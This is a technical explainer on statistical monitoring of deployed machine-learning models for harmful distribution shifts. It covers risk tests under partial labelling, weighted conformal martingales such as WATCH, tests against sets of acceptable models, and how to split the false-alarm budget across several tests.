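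To get an answer sooner, the bank could extrapolate from early reports. If customers usually report half of all frauds in the first week, the bank doubles the first week's count to estimate the total. Solozobov warns that this assumes a stable reporting pattern. If a new app leads customers to report three quarters of frauds in the first week, the estimate rises by 50% without any increase in fraud.

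Labels may also arrive only at every k-th step. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* then uses corrected estimates at the labelled steps and the uncertainty-based bound of Schirmer and colleagues in between. In an image experiment, combining the two was faster than using only the labelled steps. But the guarantee then depends again on the assumption about wrong flags and missed errors, and it depends on it more when labels are rarer.

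### Labels for only some cases

A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. The guarantee of a test that uses these labels therefore covers only the risk among approved applicants.

Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants. The model's error rate is 5% among approved applicants and 30% among rejected ones, or 15% overall. If the error rate among rejected applicants rises to 55%, the overall rate rises to 25%, but the data the lender sees doesn't change. If the lender instead relaxes its approval rule and accepts riskier applicants, more of its loans default, and the test may raise an alarm even though the model is as accurate as before.

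One way to keep a valid guarantee for all applicants is to count every unlabelled case as a loss of 0. This can only understate the risk, so it can't cause false alarms, but it makes real harm harder to detect. Cao proves that if labels exist only for a certain region of the inputs, the data can show that the overall risk exceeds the limit only if the errors inside that region are enough to exceed it on their own. For example, if the limit is 0.10 and only the 60% of applicants who are approved have labels, the error rate among them would have to be above 16.7%.

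The lender could also approve a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject and give each of their losses a weight of 20. The expected weighted loss then equals the expected loss over all applicants. The betting test from the fixed-limit section still works, because a very large loss can only increase the bettor's wealth. However, the few heavily weighted cases make the wealth erratic, so the bettor has to make smaller bets. The lender also loses money on the extra defaults.

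Synthetic labels don't solve the problem, because correcting them with real labels works only if the labelled cases represent the unlabelled ones. If the judge's synthetic labels put the error rate ten points too high for approved applicants and ten points too low for rejected ones, a correction learned from the approved group leaves the estimate for the rejected group twenty points too low.

When users can choose which cases to label, the timing of the labels matters more than their total number. In the earlier miscoverage example with an average run length of 20,000, the best bettor needs about 223 cases to detect the change if every case is labeled. If only a random 1% of cases are ever labeled, it needs about 22,300. Detection is much faster if users label a few cases while the model does well and every case once the labels suggest a problem.

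Even so, Cao proves that a rule that uses only earlier labels to decide when to request the next one has an unavoidable extra delay. If the rule may label 1% of cases under normal conditions, a change can occur just after one label, about 100 cases before the next. To a first approximation, the worst-case delay in this example is at least 223 + 100 = 323 cases.

Unlabelled inputs can remove the extra 100. In Cao's design, a change in the inputs switches on intensive labelling, but only the labels can trigger an alarm. This makes precise Kore and colleagues' suggestion that a drift alarm should lead to more labelling. The false-alarm guarantee holds under any input shift that keeps the risk within the limit. If the inputs don't change, they can't shorten the wait, so Cao reserves part of the budget for a rule that uses only past labels.

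The label budget applies only while the inputs resemble the source data. After a benign shift, the design can request almost every label. In Washington, DC, it would probably have requested thousands of labels even though the error rate had fallen.

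## Exchangeability tests changed to allow expected shifts

Exchangeability tests raise alarms about benign shifts because their null hypothesis allows no change. One remedy is to keep the betting test but widen the null so that changes the user expects no longer count as evidence against it.

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) describes an early test of this kind, which allows label shift. In its example, the task is to tell colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms, and a user may want an alarm about a new strain but not about an epidemic of a known one. The test therefore ranks each new case only among cases with the same label. If flu becomes three times as common but its symptoms stay the same, the p-values stay uniform.

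Vovk tried this on 9,298 scanned handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, which is known not to be exchangeable. The wealth of an ordinary conformal martingale passed 10¹⁸, while the same-label version reached about 10¹⁰. A third martingale, which used only the labels, ended higher than the ordinary one. So the mix of digits had changed a great deal, and their appearance had changed too.

However, label shift can be harmful. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's example, a larger share of class 1 can double the error rate without changing the distribution of features within either class. Vovk's test would treat this as an allowed change.

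### Weighted p-values

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to allow covariate shift instead. It gives each point a weight w(x), the density ratio, which is how many times more common that input is in deployment than on the source. The p-value becomes

p = (weight of points with higher scores + θ × weight of points with the same score) / total weight.

As before, θ breaks ties and the new point ties with itself. Equal weights give the ordinary p-value.

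Suppose 20% of patients are old in the source data and 60% in deployment. Old patients then have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and young patients have a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The calibration sample contains four young patients, with prediction errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one old patient, with an error of 8. A new patient, who is old, has a prediction error of 6.

| | Higher scores | New patient | Total | p-value if θ = 0.5 |
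|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Weighted | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.56 |

A bettor who bets on small p-values by multiplying their capital by 1.5 − p gains 25% without weights and loses 6% with them, because an error of 6 is large for a mostly young population but ordinary for a mostly old one.

The same weights can correct the prediction sets. A weighted set contains every label whose weighted p-value exceeds the accepted miscoverage rate, so it grows or shrinks as the mix of patients changes.

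### How WATCH works

WATCH runs two martingales side by side and adapts in four steps:

1. At first, both are ordinary conformal martingales. The main martingale scores each point by its prediction error. The input martingale ignores the label and scores each input by its distance to the nearest neighbour.
2. When the input martingale's wealth passes a preset threshold, WATCH freezes the calibration set, which by then includes the deployment points seen so far.
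3. WATCH trains a classifier to tell source inputs from new ones and updates it as points arrive. If the classifier has seen equal numbers of both and gives an input odds of 3 to 1 of being new, the estimated density ratio is 3.
4. The main martingale switches to weighted p-values. WATCH raises an alarm only if this martingale's wealth reaches the alarm threshold.

The main martingale uses no weights until the input martingale detects the shift, so it may raise an alarm first, even if weights could correct for the shift. Points that arrive between the shift and its detection also enter the calibration set as if they came from the source. A hundred such points have little effect in a calibration set of 11,000 but a large effect in one of 200.

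### The null hypothesis and a corrected theorem

The null hypothesis of WATCH has two parts:

- Until adaptation begins, the points are independent draws from the source.
- From then on, they are independent draws from a distribution with the same P(Y|X) as the source and an input density equal to the source density times the estimated ratio ŵ(x).

An alarm is therefore evidence that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, that the estimated ratio is wrong, or that the points are not independent, but it does not show which.

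Prinster and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that covers other kinds of expected change. The first four versions of their paper wrongly claimed that weighted p-values are independent and uniform whenever the weights are correct. They found the error after using Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, to review the theory.

The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency. It requires that once the unordered collection of past points (the "bag") is known, their order gives no further information about the next point.

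Their counterexample has three points, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third point equals the second, and if they match, the third is another fair coin flip. The sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 have the same bag but lead to different third points, 1 and 0, so the condition fails.

Each p-value is still uniform on its own, but the second helps predict the third. Even though the weights are correct, a bettor who bets on a small third p-value only when the second is below ½ makes an average profit of 8.3%. The game is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply. WATCH's null hypothesis meets the condition because its points are independent.

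A different gap affects WATCH. Its weighted p-values are not independent, because they all use the same frozen calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few large errors, later p-values will tend to be too small. Prinster and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds if the user draws a new calibration set for every point, or if the set is so large that its scores match the source distribution exactly.

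By a rough calculation, the mean p-value is typically off by about 1/√(12n) with n unweighted calibration points. The best bettor using factors of the form 1 + b(p − ½) can then gain about 1/(2n) in log wealth per point. It reaches a wealth of 100, and so raises a false alarm, after about 9.2n points, or about 9,200 points when n = 1,000. WATCH places larger bets, which tend to lose wealth on such a small error, so its false alarms would probably come later or not at all.

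*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) has the same gap, with a frozen reference set of 500 scores. It therefore reports false-alarm rates measured on test streams and does not claim a proven limit on them. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a way to close the gap by keeping the reference set fixed and adding a penalty large enough to cover its estimation error.

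Weights make the calibration error larger. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that this error depends on the mean squared weight under the source distribution. In the example with old and young patients, the mean square is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so if the scores are unrelated to age, 1,000 weighted calibration points give about the same error as 500 unweighted ones. If some inputs become so much more common that the mean square is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly than the usual square-root rate.

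### Experiments with benign and harmful shifts

Prinster and colleagues' main test of benign shift used the medical-expenditure data described earlier. After the 500th patient in each stream of 3,000, they shifted the data towards younger, better-educated patients. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had risen. With weights, the martingale raised no alarm, coverage stayed at about 90%, and the prediction intervals became narrower.

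The plots show averages over 200 runs, so they do not show how many individual runs raised an alarm. Similar tests gave similar results on the bicycle data, where the shift was to colder, windier days, and on the superconductor data.

A second experiment changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs. With only clean images, neither martingale raised an alarm. When more than half the images were clean and the rest had the mildest change, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. At the third of five levels of brightness change, with 40% clean images, the weighted martingale's wealth rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. At the fifth level, with 30% clean images, the weighted martingale raised an alarm.

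The ordinary martingale's alarm at the mildest level of corruption had some basis. In a supplementary measurement, the unweighted method's performance fell quickly at every level, so a user who does not reweight the prediction sets might have wanted that alarm.

Across several types of corruption, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one. It missed slightly more harmful shifts on digits and mildly corrupted photographs, but slightly fewer on severely corrupted photographs.

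### Diagnosing the cause

The two martingales also give a rough diagnosis of what caused an alarm. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to concept shift. If both do, WATCH reports a covariate shift too extreme to correct. On the medical data, the average wealth paths fitted this scheme for a benign covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift.

But real changes can combine the two. If an epidemic brings in older patients and a new strain changes their symptoms, both martingales may raise an alarm, and WATCH will attribute the change to the inputs alone. If the input martingale raises no alarm, the covariate shift may also just be too small or too recent to detect.

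*What Changed?* (2026) compared its own diagnostic monitor with a re-implementation of WATCH. WATCH was much faster on strong shifts and recognised covariate shift within 55 to 103 points. The paper's monitor took 500 to 1,650 points longer, but in the same runs it raised no false alarms, missed no shifts and identified every shift type correctly.

### Correctable does not mean harmless

WATCH may raise an alarm when a model improves. Suppose a hospital adopts a more reliable laboratory test, so the labels become less noisy and the model's errors shrink. P(Y|X) has changed, so the null is false, and WATCH bets on large p-values as well as small ones. Its definition of a benign shift requires coverage to equal the nominal level exactly, at every level, so prediction sets that contain the true label more often than that also violate it.

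A poor estimate of the density ratio can have the same effect. In a simulation by Prinster and colleagues, logistic regression estimated the ratio poorly because no straight boundary separates the old inputs from the new ones. Coverage rose well above its target, and WATCH raised an alarm. When a neural network estimated the ratio instead, coverage stayed on target and WATCH raised no alarm.

The opposite problem, a harmful shift that raises no alarm, is worse for someone who monitors risk. Suppose the model errs on 5% of young patients and 25% of old ones. When the share of old patients rises from 20% to 60%, the error rate rises from 9% to 17%. This shift is harmful for a user with a tolerance of 0.05, but if the estimated ratio is correct, the null hypothesis of WATCH is true and WATCH should not raise an alarm. Larger prediction sets can restore coverage, but they don't make the model's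 single best predictions more accurate.

WATCH does penalise the extreme case in which a prediction set contains every possible label. This happens when the new point's share of the total weight is at least the accepted miscoverage. WATCH then sets θ to 0, which makes the p-value smaller and an alarm more likely. In the worked example, the new patient has 3/8 of the weight, so with an accepted miscoverage of 10% the p-value would fall from 0.56 to 0.375. WATCH does not penalise sets that grow but still exclude a few labels.

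A wrong ratio can also hide a concept shift. Suppose the share of old patients rises only to 40%, but the estimated ratio implies 60%. Without concept shift, the error rate would be 13%, but the weighted calibration set implies 17%. If a new strain raises the true error rate to 17%, a martingale whose score records only whether each prediction is right will not detect the concept shift.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a procedure for checking the ratio from unlabelled inputs. Users fix the ratio, a list of features and a tolerance for each feature in advance. The procedure computes a confidence sequence for each feature's mean in deployment and confirms the ratio once every interval lies within the tolerance around the value that the ratio implies. If the ratio is out of tolerance for any feature, the chance of ever confirming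 it is at most δ. If the source values must also be estimated, with error probability η, the bound becomes δ + η.

Confirmation can take a lot of data. Suppose the ratio implies that 60% of patients are old, and the tolerance is three percentage points. With the simplest of Choi's confidence sequences and δ = 0.05, confirmation takes about 13,000 inputs even if exactly 60% of the observed patients are old. The result covers only the listed features, not concept shift.

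Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring*, avoid density ratios by testing whether two responses to the same input have the same distribution. To monitor a model that outputs probabilities, a user can draw a random label from its prediction for each input and compare it with the true label. The null hypothesis allows any change in the inputs but requires the predicted probabilities to be correct from the start, so a model that was already slightly miscalibrated on the source can trigger an alarm without any shift.

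### Testing against a set of acceptable models

An estimated density ratio is almost never exactly right, so WATCH's null hypothesis is usually slightly false as soon as adaptation begins. Kurečka and colleagues faced the same problem with learned models of an agent's environment, so they test a set of acceptable models rather than a single one.

Their running example is an agent that moves left or right along a line. The learned model gives each move a 75% chance of success, and the set of acceptable models allows 65% to 85%. Unmodelled wind then raises the success rate of moves to the right to 95%. A bet on such a move pays 1.1 if it succeeds and 0.4 if it fails. Even at 85%, the expected payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet makes no profit on average under any acceptable model. If the agent keeps moving right in the wind, the wealth from these bets reaches 20 after about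 67 steps.

If the true success rate were 80%, a test against exactly 75% would eventually raise an alarm, after about 430 steps with the best bet, even though the wider null would still be true. Kurečka and colleagues checked 148 cases in which the surroundings matched the model or stayed within the set. The observed false-alarm rate stayed below the allowed 5% in every case.

The width of the set is a tolerance measured in transition probability. It can be expressed as harm instead if the two outcomes are "error" and "correct" and the set contains every error probability from 0 to c. The bets 1 + λ(z − c) are fair or unfavourable under every model in this set, and they give the risk test with a fixed limit. That test is a special case of monitoring against a set of models.

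A similar change could make WATCH less sensitive to small errors in the ratio. For example, its null could allow the density of the p-values to be between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of requiring exactly 1. At a nominal miscoverage of 10%, actual miscoverage could then be between 8% and 12% without making the null false. Choi applies the same principle to inputs by testing for shifts that go beyond a region the user has declared acceptable.

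### Running both kinds of test

A user can run a risk test and WATCH on the same stream and base disruptive actions, such as taking the model out of service, on the risk test. The martingales provide early warning and help explain the cause. An alarm from the input martingale can trigger extra labelling, as in Cao's design, or human review.

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Risk test | Likely explanation |
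|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | The inputs changed, but the risk is acceptable |
| Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Difficult cases became more common |
| No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Labels relate differently to inputs, and the model is worse |
| No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | The relation changed, but the risk fell or is still acceptable |
| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Both changed, or the estimated ratio is poor |

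These explanations are provisional, because a test that has not raised an alarm may only need more data, but they still help the user choose a repair. If difficult cases became more common, the old labels are still correct and the user can give such cases more weight in retraining. If the relationship between inputs and labels changed, the user needs new labels.

How to split the error budget δ depends on what each alarm triggers. If only the risk test can trigger the costly action, it can use all of δ. The user can then set separate error levels for the martingales, based on the cost of unnecessary labelling.

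If an alarm from either test triggers the same action, the tests' error probabilities have to add up to δ. With δ = 0.05, a user might give 0.04 to the risk test and 0.01 to the weighted martingale, which sets their thresholds at 25 and 100. In the earlier miscoverage example, with a limit of 0.10 and a rise to 0.20, the best betting strategy for the risk test needs about 72 data points instead of 67. If the risk test compares against a source bound, its 0.04 also has to cover the chance that the bound is wrong.

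The split is valid for two or more tests, however strongly they depend on each other. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* divides its error level α equally among 50 martingales with different starting times, so each threshold rises from 1/α to 50/α. For restarted tests, the chances of a false alarm within a given period add up in the same way. If two detectors each have a guaranteed average run length of 40,000, the chance that either raises a false alarm in the first 1,000 points is at most 5%.

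Simply averaging the two wealth processes is unsafe because Ville's inequality does not apply to the average. An ordinary conformal martingale is a martingale given only the past p-values, but not necessarily given the past losses as well.

The combined limit of 0.05 applies only while both null hypotheses are true. During a benign concept shift, the weighted martingale may well raise an alarm, and only the risk test's limit of 0.04 still applies. A user who wants to limit unnecessary shutdowns should therefore let only the risk test trigger a shutdown.
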